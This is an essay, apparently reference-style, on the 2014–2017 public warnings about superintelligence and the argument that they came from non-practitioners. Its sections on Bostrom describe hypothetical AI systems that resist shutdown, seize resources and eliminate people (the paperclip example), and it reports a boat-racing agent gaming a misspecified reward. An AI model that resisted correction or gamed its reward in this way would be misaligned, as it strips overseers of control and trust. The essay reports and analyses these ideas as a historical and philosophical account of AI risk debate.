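# The argument that AI risk warnings came from people who did not build AI

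## The warnings about superintelligence, 2014 to 2017

Between 2014 and 2017, several famous people warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day surpass humans and escape their control. They included a philosopher, Nick Bostrom; two scientists, Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees; and two technology entrepreneurs, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. None of the five had made a career of designing, training or doing technical research on AI systems. Many AI researchers, executives and journalists replied that the warnings deserved little weight because they came from outsiders rather than practitioners, the people in universities and companies who do this work. Judging this reply, the outsider argument, requires some knowledge of what the warnings were and of the state of AI at the time.

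Human-level AI is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Authors and surveys define it differently, some by the jobs a machine could hold and some by the tasks it could perform. Nothing that existed in 2014 came close to meeting any of these definitions.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that can beat every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

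An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition excludes a war that killed millions but left civilisation able to recover, though it could include a future in which people survived with no further say over what happened to them.

### Bostrom's argument

The fullest statement of the worry came from Nick Bostrom, a professor of philosophy at Oxford who directed the Future of Humanity Institute there. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins by comparing people with gorillas. Humans dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and the gorillas' fate now depends more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. A machine with a similar advantage over people could leave humanity in the gorillas' position.

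Bostrom draws on I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, to explain how a machine might get so far ahead. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also design machines better than any human could. It could produce a successor better than itself, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

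Bostrom's book is largely about that proviso. Its argument rests on two claims about goals and does not depend on malice. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's capability does not determine its goals, so a highly intelligent machine could pursue a pointless or harmful goal as competently as a good one. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources.

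In the best-known illustration, Bostrom (2014) imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal was to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. He described it in a September interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. The system would have a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off and fewer paperclips would result. It would also have a use for the atoms in their bodies. Goals that sound kinder are not obviously safer. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* reported another of Bostrom's examples, in which engineers instruct the machines to make humans smile and the machines implant electrodes in everyone's facial muscles. In a variant, the machines are instructed never to harm a human, and they comply by preventing any more humans from being born. In each example, the system follows its instructions, but its makers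 failed to specify what they meant.

People who write ordinary software constantly make this kind of mistake and then fix it. Bostrom treated superintelligence differently because a fix might not be possible. A system capable enough to pursue its goal against human opposition would foresee attempts to shut it down or rewrite it and guard against them. He therefore thought it looked as if humanity "will only get one chance" at what he called the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what people would want. This step is the most consequential in the argument and the hardest to test, because no experiment on a weak system can show directly how a vastly stronger one would behave.

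Bostrom hedged all of this heavily. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the reasoning hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the central thesis as two qualified claims, that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it. Neither claim is a prediction. In his preface, Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were "probably wrong". He claimed only that the alternatives were worse, including the common view that one could safely ignore the subject for the time being.

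Bostrom was just as careful about dates. He denied that his case depended on any approaching breakthrough, thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive during the century, and answered "Nobody knows" when his interviewer asked how long was left. He reported a set of small surveys that asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought these figures too confident, and wanted more weight on the possibility that such a machine would still not exist in 2075 or even 2100. He was therefore more cautious about timing than the experts, contrary to the picture of a philosopher announcing imminent doom to sceptical experts. But he gave higher odds than they did to superintelligence arriving soon after human-level AI, and to the outcome being either extremely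 good or extremely bad. Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*, that mischaracterisations of Bostrom and his endorsers were everywhere.

### The people who carried the warning to the public

Few members of the public read a dense book from a university press. Most learned of the idea from a newspaper headline or a remark by a well-known person. The first of these remarks was published before the book.

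On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by the theoretical physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, prompted by a new Johnny Depp film. The four wrote that creating AI would be the largest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". No physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, they wrote, and such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had argued. The short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone could. They compared humanity's attitude to that of people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

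Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The third, Stuart Russell, was a practitioner by any definition, as a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Readers could easily miss him because *The Independent* and other outlets named only Hawking in their headlines. TechRadar used *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, though its reporter listed the co-authors further down. io9's headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our ‘Worst Mistake In History’*, also changed the claim. The four had said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was potentially the worst mistake in history, not AI itself, whose potential benefits they described as huge.

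Hawking gave a much shorter warning that December. He had motor neurone disease and communicated through a computer, and an interviewer asked him about its new software, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But he said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them.

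Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, returned to the subject more often than anyone. On 2 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reproduced the post. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that, at an MIT symposium in late October, he compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will hold the demon. That comparison made the headlines, but a longer extract from the same remarks, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published, is milder. Musk said that if he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined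 to favour some regulatory oversight.

By July 2017, when he addressed a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island, Musk sounded more certain. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reported, and said governments should regulate it before the harm appeared, because afterwards would be too late. He also offered a credential, saying "I have access to the very most cutting edge AI", according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*. The claim had some basis, since Musk had helped to found OpenAI, an AI laboratory, in 2015, and had given $10 million that year to the Future of Life Institute, a body concerned with existential risks. But having access is not the same as having done the research, and his listeners could not check what he had seen. His imagery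 did not help either. He told the governors that people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people, whereas Bostrom had made a point of saying that his own concern had nothing in particular to do with robots.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed his concern on 28 January 2015 during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote, as quoted in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). Gates expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he expected them to be intelligent enough to be a concern. He has since become much more insistent, saying in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August 2026 that dealing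 with the risks of AI should be "the world's top priority".

Martin Rees, a cosmologist at Cambridge, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, sounded the least alarmed. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he wrote that a machine with a mind of its own might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes", or might treat people as an encumbrance. He thought the disagreement over AI was about speed. Few people doubted that machines would overtake more and more human abilities, but the cautious expected it to take centuries and others expected decades. Rees claimed no special foresight. In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), he told a self-deprecating story about a tycoon who mistook him for an astrologer, and said that scientists are "rotten forecasters".

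These statements differ a good deal in strength, but all except the *Independent* article share the weakness of giving a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. Someone who heard that AI was a demon, or the end of the human race, had no argument to examine and could only ask whether the speaker was likely to know. Journalists soon asked the same question, and Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) gave one answer in its title.

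### What AI could and could not do

The warnings sounded strange next to the AI systems of the time, although those systems were improving. From 2012 onwards neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, made rapid gains at naming the objects in photographs. By 2015 DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, had a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none, much sooner than expected. Bostrom had estimated that at the current rate of progress programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, and leading researchers assumed much the same. Metz recounts that only two weeks before the announcement Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had called the existence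 of such a machine unlikely. Within months AlphaGo also defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. But AlphaGo could only play Go. Machine translation was useful but full of errors, and digital assistants such as Siri answered simple questions. No system had anything like common sense or an adult's grasp of language, which many researchers believed would be about as hard to build as human-level AI. In the week of Musk's speech to the governors, Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, observed that a program which excelled at chess would fail miserably if asked to describe a chair, and pointed to new footage of a security robot that had ended up in a fountain.

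One modest experiment from these years resembled Bostrom's examples, in that a program effectively pursued a badly specified goal. Researchers at OpenAI trained the program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that a high score meant racing well. Metz writes that it learned to collect points by spinning in circles, while hitting walls and ramming other boats. But the program was confined to a video game, where the researchers could watch it, stop it and change the reward.

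## What the argument claims and who made it

People who worked with systems this limited often found talk of superintelligence exasperating, and some of them complained that the people talking about it did not know the field. Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, was one of the earlier ones. In November 2014, while running another robot company, Rethink Robotics, he wrote an essay for its website, which also appeared as Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He began by complaining about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" who were speculating about malevolent machines, and he told readers to relax. He wrote that the worry came from "fundamental misunderstandings" of AI's progress and of how far off a machine with its own intentions was. He thought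 such a machine was most likely centuries away. Brooks did not name the people he had in mind, but Motherboard set him against Musk and Hawking and called his essay an "internet suplex", a reference to the wrestling throw.

Gates's remark on Reddit the following January prompted a fuller statement of the argument, in a Popular Science article by Erik Sofge. Sofge had already sent questions about superintelligence to several people in machine learning for another piece. He said he had picked them for their research and professional experience, not for any opinions they had published. "If anyone knows whether it's time to panic, it's these researchers," he wrote. He reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. He asked why, if the people who knew the research best gave the subject a low priority, "random, unsupported comments from anyone",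 even Bill Gates, should persuade the public otherwise.

Sofge also checked Musk's written claim that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. He asked Vicarious, an AI start-up Musk had invested in to keep an eye on the field, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded from the reply that it was doing nothing. This was a fair way to use practitioners against an outsider, because Musk had made a factual claim about AI companies that an AI company could confirm or deny. On the larger question of AI risk, the researchers in Sofge's article were milder than the article itself. Facebook's Yann LeCun called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons exaggerated but also misinterpreted. Yoshua Bengio, who ran the machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, spoke about the present and, by Sofge's account, left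 the distant future open.

In February 2015 the website Fusion published a profile of Andrew Ng, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, with a headline promising the view of "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence". Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. The profile described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" and imagined Ng putting his face in his hands at their remarks. In the quotations from Ng, he comments on no one's credentials but his own. Speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", he said he saw no realistic path from that technology to software that turned evil. He compared working to prevent it to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem in hundreds of years. When the interviewer asked whether a machine might be sentient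 in 40 years, Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the profile pointed out that he had not answered.

Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager, wrote the version with the most direct title, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, for Marginal Revolution in May 2015. He wrote that none of Musk, Hawking and Gates were AI researchers "or have worked substantially with AI that I know of". He then quoted four people he called actual AI researchers. One was LeCun, quoted from Sofge's interviews. Speaking of people who asked what would stop a benevolent machine from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards, LeCun said, "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists." Another was Michael Littman of Brown University, whose department promoted the post on its blog. The department's summary, *Michael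 Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015), said Musk, Hawking and Gates had voiced concern despite "a lack of AI expertise", and omitted Naam's qualifier "that I know of".

By then the argument was common enough for an opponent to recognise it as a recurring one. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post also from May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Sofge, the Fusion profile and Naam as three examples. Alexander recalled that around 2007 people dismissed the subject because nobody believed in it except "random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken, people said instead that no "real experts in the field" believed in it. This is a partisan's memory of arguments he took part in, but it fits the dates. Nobody needed to point out that those giving the warnings did not build AI until they included people whose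 opinion the public might otherwise respect. Alexander answered with a list of AI researchers who took the danger seriously.

Eric Schmidt gave the shortest version of the argument in June 2016, when he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Responding to Hawking's and Musk's predictions at a conference in Stockholm, he said Hawking was a brilliant man but "not a computer scientist" and Musk was "a physicist, not a computer scientist", according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*. He also said that if computers ever tried to destroy people, people would notice and start turning the computers off, and that a race between the two to the last computer was the plot of a film. Business Insider added that Google's DeepMind had described a "big red button" for AI in an academic paper, so some of Google's researchers evidently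 thought that turning a machine off was a problem worth studying.

Brooks repeated the point in WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything*, a June 2016 radio interview, where he complained that a number of scientists and engineers from outside the field "have misinterpreted AI". He spoke at MIT in July 2017, two days after Musk told the US governors that AI threatened civilisation. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying that people who gave such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He said people like him, however, knew "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". Brooks suggested that if Musk wanted regulation, it could start with the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas. Robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon also spoke against Musk at the event.

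### Calo's two versions

Three weeks later the argument reached legal scholarship. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, posted a draft of *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) on 9 August. He wrote that nothing in the technical literature suggested that AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. He said this explained why claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field". The Irish Times quoted that sentence in *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* and added "Ouch." It introduced Calo as an expert on cyber and robotics law.

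The *UC Davis Law Review* published the essay in December with two changes to the sentence. It now begins "Some say this explains why", which attributes the claim to others instead of Calo, and it says the people in question "lack work experience in the field". The only source footnote 161 cites for "some" is a July 2017 TechCrunch interview in which Brooks, a roboticist, again said that the alarmists do not work in AI.

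The other alteration changes the test from formal training in AI to work experience in it. A person can have either without the other, like a self-taught engineer who has worked in AI for years without a relevant degree. The new wording matches its footnote, because Brooks had been talking about work experience. It also removes an awkwardness, since the published essay contains the sentence "I am a law professor with no formal training in AI." With the August wording, Calo would have been discounting Bostrom for lacking training that Calo had said some thirty pages earlier he lacked too. It is impossible to tell from the text whether this was his reason for the change.

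In the published essay, Calo still rejects an existential threat from AI "in anything like the foreseeable future" and finds that prominent AI researchers have challenged Bostrom "convincingly". He also admits an exception to the rule in a later footnote, which names Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in *The Independent*, as one of a "handful of AI experts" who had joined Musk in publicly voicing concern.

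The same argument appeared a year later in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 people, most of them leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In the introduction, Ford refers to the prominent public figures who had warned about AI, "none of whom are actual AI experts", and then says that the opinions of the experts in the book deserve "significant weight". But Ford was less dismissive than Sofge or Schmidt. He described Bostrom's case as a careful argument and interviewed him for balance.

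### What the argument assumes

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. The people who warn about superintelligence are outsiders.
2. Practitioners do not share their alarm.
3. Building AI is the expertise that bears on whether superintelligence is a danger.
4. So the warnings deserve little weight.

Hardly anyone stated the whole argument. Schmidt gave only the first premise and let his audience fill in the rest. Naam gave the first two. Brooks gave some support for the third by saying that builders know how hard it is to make anything work. Sofge put the whole argument into one sentence, a question about Bill Gates.

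The argument's conclusion is about how much to trust the warnings. This is weaker than claiming they are false, since an outsider can be right through good reasoning or luck. If the premises were all true, they would support the view that a listener with only the speakers' word to go on should believe the practitioners. Several people who made the argument wrote as if it established more, and moved straight from the warners' lack of credentials to talk of hysteria or science fiction.

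The first premise means different things depending on the speaker. Schmidt's test was being a computer scientist, which many people who had never worked on AI would pass. Sofge's was being an AI researcher. Ng spoke for people who ship AI technology, and Brooks for those who get it to work in products, a standard that might exclude a university professor such as Bengio, whom Sofge had quoted as a genuine researcher. Calo tried both training and employment as tests. Musk, Hawking and Gates fail most of these tests, which is probably why nobody was troubled by the differences, but the differences matter more for people who are closer to qualifying.

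The argument's own sources cast doubt on its other two premises. Ford asked each of his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and largely let them define the term. Only two would answer on the record: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then working at Google, said 2029, and Brooks said 2200. Experts who disagree by 171 years can hardly offer a single verdict for outsiders to defer to, and Ford himself wrote that "no one really knows". Brooks's 2014 essay had cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found no difference between the predictions of experts and those of non-experts. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, which is as good a reason to distrust a roboticist who says "centuries" as it is to distrust Musk on dates.

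### Three ways to use it

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a computer scientist's catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, has separate entries for "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". He was right to separate them, because people have used the outsider argument to attack the warners, to recommend other experts, or to explain a mistake they thought the warners had made. People need to establish something different for each of these uses to succeed.

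An attack on the warners is an ad hominem argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes as bringing negative aspects of an arguer, or of the arguer's situation, to bear on the view they are advancing. Schmidt's remark about Hawking is an example if it stands alone. Such an argument is not automatically a fallacy. When someone asks to be believed on their word, it is reasonable to ask how reliable they are, and much of what reached the public in 2014 and 2015 rested on the speaker's word. Musk's line about summoning a demon came with almost no reasoning, so listeners could judge it only by its source. The attack therefore works against a bare assertion but not against an argument, because readers can check an argument's steps regardless of who wrote them.

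Calo gives a light-hearted example in a footnote. He writes that Bostrom has also argued that people are probably living in a computer simulation created by their descendants. But if AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to create it, so Bostrom must be "wrong about something". The objection fails because Bostrom's simulation paper argued only that at least one of three possibilities is true, and one of them is that humanity almost certainly dies out before it can run such simulations. Even if Bostrom were wrong about simulations, that would not show he was wrong about superintelligence.

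Naam's post and Ford's introduction mainly recommend other experts. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, treated this kind of appeal as the reverse of a personal attack. In *Appeals to authority* (2012), the ad hominem uses facts about a person to destroy credibility, while the appeal to expert opinion uses them to lend support. Such appeals are often sound, and people rely on them routinely. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists questions Walton thought a listener should ask about them, including how credible the expert is and whether the claim falls within the expert's field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when authorities disagree, it is an error to base one's view on only some of them.

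So the recommendation holds only if practitioners broadly agree and the long-term danger of AI falls within their field. Yampolskiy denied that it does. He wrote that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, though both subjects have a lot to do with buildings. He therefore treated AI researchers who had not studied AI safety as outsiders, and discounted their views along with those of the psychologists and web developers who had sided with the sceptics. This reversal proves little by itself, since people who choose to study AI safety were probably already worried about it. But it does show that the argument's strength depends on which field the question is thought to belong to.

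Brooks usually made the argument for the third purpose, to explain a mistake. He held that people outside AI see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do that thing. The clearest statement by a journalist is in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a short piece from the March 2015 issue. It argues that even intellects like Musk and Hawking may lack "a solid understanding" of AI research and so fall back on "specious assumptions, drawn more from science fiction than the real world". Calo's phrase "this explains why" serves the same purpose.

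This diagnosis is the most respectable use of the argument because readers can check it. Whoever makes it must identify a specific mistake, show that the people giving the warnings made it, and show that their conclusion depended on it. Their inexperience then explains why they made the mistake, but adds nothing to the refutation. A warning that rests on a confusion about what a chess program can do fails just as badly when a computer science professor gives it. If the warning doesn't rest on that confusion, there is no mistake of this kind for inexperience to explain.

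### The argument that went unanswered

None of the three uses directly addresses Bostrom's reasoning. His claims about orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the single chance to solve the control problem all concern what would happen if a superintelligence existed, however far off it might be. A reader could accept everything Brooks wrote about the limits of image recognition and still find these claims as plausible or implausible as before. The diagnosis does more to weaken Musk's case for immediate government regulation, which depends a good deal on how soon such a machine might arrive.

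Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made a similar complaint in 2016 about a poll of AI researchers by Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. They wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni was "not even addressing" the reason for the book's impact, which was its explanation of the problem.

Several of the critics also made substantive objections alongside their remarks about credentials. Schmidt argued that people could switch the system off, but Bostrom had already argued that a capable enough system would foresee the attempt. Naam doubted that anyone would want to build a sentient machine, since nobody wants a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. That is sensible, but the paperclip system doesn't need to be sentient and never refuses an instruction. Calo's objection addressed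 Bostrom's argument most directly. He pointed out that the paperclip system has to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity, and he found the combination unlikely. Bostrom disagrees, since under the orthogonality thesis the two can go together. Calo didn't argue for his doubt at length, but it is an objection to the reasoning, and its merit doesn't depend on whether Bostrom has built AI.

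### Outsiders on the other side

Many of the people who made the outsider argument were outsiders too. Calo taught law. Sofge and the writer of the Fusion profile were journalists, and Ford's book describes him as "author, futurist". Naam told his readers "I'm not an AI researcher", though he had managed AI researchers for years. Schmidt was trained as a computer scientist, so he met the standard he applied to Hawking, but he was known for running software companies and might not have met Sofge's standard.

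Someone who is only recommending experts does not need their expertise. Naam could report what LeCun and Littman thought without being able to do their work, just as a person without medical training can advise a friend to see a doctor. He was also open about his own position.

It matters more when the speaker also gives a technical verdict. Sofge wrote that only a science fiction writer, "or someone who isn't a computer scientist", could imagine the puzzle of human-level intelligence suddenly solving itself. By the article's own rule, readers should give this judgment about computer science no more weight than they give to Gates. The same goes for Calo's "convincingly". If such judgments should be assessed by the reasons given for them, so should Bostrom's. Otherwise, they rely on the authority of the practitioners quoted nearby.

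A writer who borrows the authority of AI researchers also chooses which researchers to ask. Alexander complained that articles of this kind kept quoting "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers", including Ng and LeCun, without mentioning that others disagreed. The Fusion profile was an exception. Its account of Ng also mentioned that some practitioners were less optimistic, such as Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

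## Why people who built AI found it persuasive

Brooks, Ng and the other practitioners whom journalists quoted based their scepticism on their own work, not on press coverage. They saw almost no resemblance between the machines they were building and those the warnings described.

### Robots that did not know people existed

Brooks's 2014 essay makes this comparison most fully. His main example was the Roomba, which he thought perhaps had more volition and intention than any other robot in the world. A Roomba comes out on schedule to clean the floor, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved since its last visit, and avoids falling down the stairs. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it stops exploring and circles the same patch until the rattling dies down. But it doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles. Brooks pointed out on Robohub that even sheep have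 some understanding of what a human is. The Roomba doesn't know that humans or houses exist, so it can't know that it is cleaning a house for humans.

Baxter, an industrial robot from Brooks's next company, was programmed with slightly more knowledge of people. It stopped and backed off if it bumped into someone, and if it dropped a part on the way to a box, it could detect that there was no point in finishing the movement. But it could not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give such robots the broad knowledge of Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

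Less famous practitioners described their work in similar terms. Govia (2018) interviewed seven AI specialists, most of them in or around the University of Waterloo in Canada, for *Beneath the Hype*, a master's thesis in anthropology. One doctoral student said the state of the art two years earlier was a robot that could work out that a chair was blocking its way down a hallway and move it. The student expected graduates who joined driverless-car companies to spend their time on route planning and image recognition, not on what such cars would mean for society.

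Brooks's remark about the difficulty of getting anything to work "at product level" came from experience. He had spent years dealing with the difference between a demonstration, which only has to succeed once in a room its makers have prepared, and a product, which has to work in thousands of strangers' homes.

Brooks's experience was good evidence against anyone who thought a dangerous machine was imminent. He also had a reason to expect slow progress. He wrote that people had been building winged aircraft for over a century but had only recently made one that could land on a branch as a bird does. Faster computers had helped, but someone first had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. More computing power alone would likewise not produce a machine that understood the world, he argued. This is a reasonable argument about pace, though it leaves open whether a builder's experience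 can support forecasts over many decades. Some of Brooks's allies claimed much more. At the same MIT event, according to Axios, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Brady could know from his work who was in charge of warehouse robots in 2017, but that was not enough to support a claim about all future technology.

The robots also support part of Bostrom's case. The Roomba takes no account of people and is harmless because it is small and weak. Bostrom's paperclip system would take no account of them either, but it would be far more capable. If builders find it this hard to make a simple machine do what they want, that gives little reason to expect it to be easy with a powerful one.

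### What a good label conceals

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, accused outsiders of confusing performance with competence. Performance is how well a machine does a particular task, and competence is the wider ability a person would need to do the task equally well.

His example was a program that correctly labels a photograph as showing a baby with a stuffed toy, as a person would. If asked where the baby is, the person can see that it fills the middle quarter of the picture. The program can only give each pixel a probability of being part of a baby, and it cannot infer that pixels at opposite edges of the picture can't both belong to the same baby. If someone cuts up several photographs of babies and pastes the pieces together in the wrong places, the person immediately sees a grotesque collage. The program may well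 report another baby, because it has learned to detect patches that look like eyes or feet but not how eyes and feet fit together on a body. The person could also tell a robot where to hold the bottle to feed the real baby, but the program could not.

Anyone who can name what is in the photograph can also answer the other questions, so when a person gives the right label, it is safe to assume they can do the rest. The same assumption about the program is false. Brooks compared making that assumption to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon.

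He didn't quote anyone making this mistake, but other practitioners said they had seen it. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in science and technology studies. One, who worked on robots and virtual environments, described a psychologist colleague who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. The technical staff told him not to promise speech recognition, because it didn't work on children's voices. The social scientists reviewing his proposal refused to approve it unless he did. Another interviewee thought that face recognition and self-driving cars had fascinated the public because people who saw one piece of science fiction come true concluded that "maybe all the rest of it can become real as well".

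Brooks correctly diagnosed the limits of the image programs of 2015, but his diagnosis was a weaker guide to how long those limits would last. His own essay shows why. He wrote that the labelling programs of 2014 performed much better than practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He also recalled that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the learning method that led to these programs, had no future, and he wrote, "They were wrong." By the end of 2023, commercial chatbots were answering questions about their users' photographs.

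A chess program, Brooks wrote, does not know that it is outsmarting its opponent, or even that it is playing something called chess. It still wins, and what a machine could do to people depends on its performance. Its lack of human understanding is therefore reassuring only if that lack limits what it can do, as it severely limited every existing system in 2015. The criticism that people infer a future system's danger from an existing system's success, however, fits those who were impressed by a demonstration better than it fits Bostrom, who had not reasoned that way.

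### Answering the headlines

Practitioners who replied to the warnings in public were often responding to news coverage of them. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about research priorities for making AI robust and beneficial. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused news outlets of treating it as a call to protect humanity from machines. It complained that neither the BBC nor the technology site CNET had quoted any of the researchers who helped write the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told the magazine she was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence. That May, Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) still complained that the media "relentlessly focuses"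 on Musk, Hawking and Gates.

But Popular Science exaggerated too. Its March issue explained superintelligence as the point when AI outsmarts people "(and then enslaves and slaughters them)", although Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to want to enslave people.

Littman, an AI practitioner, responded to this coverage in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, an essay for the website Live Science in January 2015. He began with two headlines about the open letter, including "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines", and then summarised Bostrom's book. He accepted its account of steadily improving computers and called its account of what a superintelligence might do a "philosophical romp", but he used arguments from his own field to attack the step linking the two, the intelligence explosion.

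Littman wrote that faster computers require more than ingenuity, because somebody has to build them, at steeply rising cost, and physics limits how fast a transistor can work. He also argued that most problems people associate with intelligence belong to a class that no known fast program can solve exactly. People get by because they "cheat", using simplified mental models that are quick but inaccurate, and no machine could accurately simulate reality faster than it happens. These are serious points, and the one about manufacturing gives a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to be slower than its name suggests. But Littman claimed that the idea "demonstrably violates" what is known about computer science, and his arguments don't show that. If people manage with rough models, a machine could surpass them with better rough models, without solving anything exactly.

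In his closing paragraphs, Littman dismissed predictions of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". Bostrom had not predicted this, since his paperclip system always pursues the goal its makers gave it. Littman had just summarised the book, so he evidently knew the written argument, but he answered the film instead. His department used this line to promote Naam's post that May. Polhemus reproduced it without any of the reasoning about transistors or hard problems, so Littman's argument reached the public without its best parts, much as Bostrom's had.

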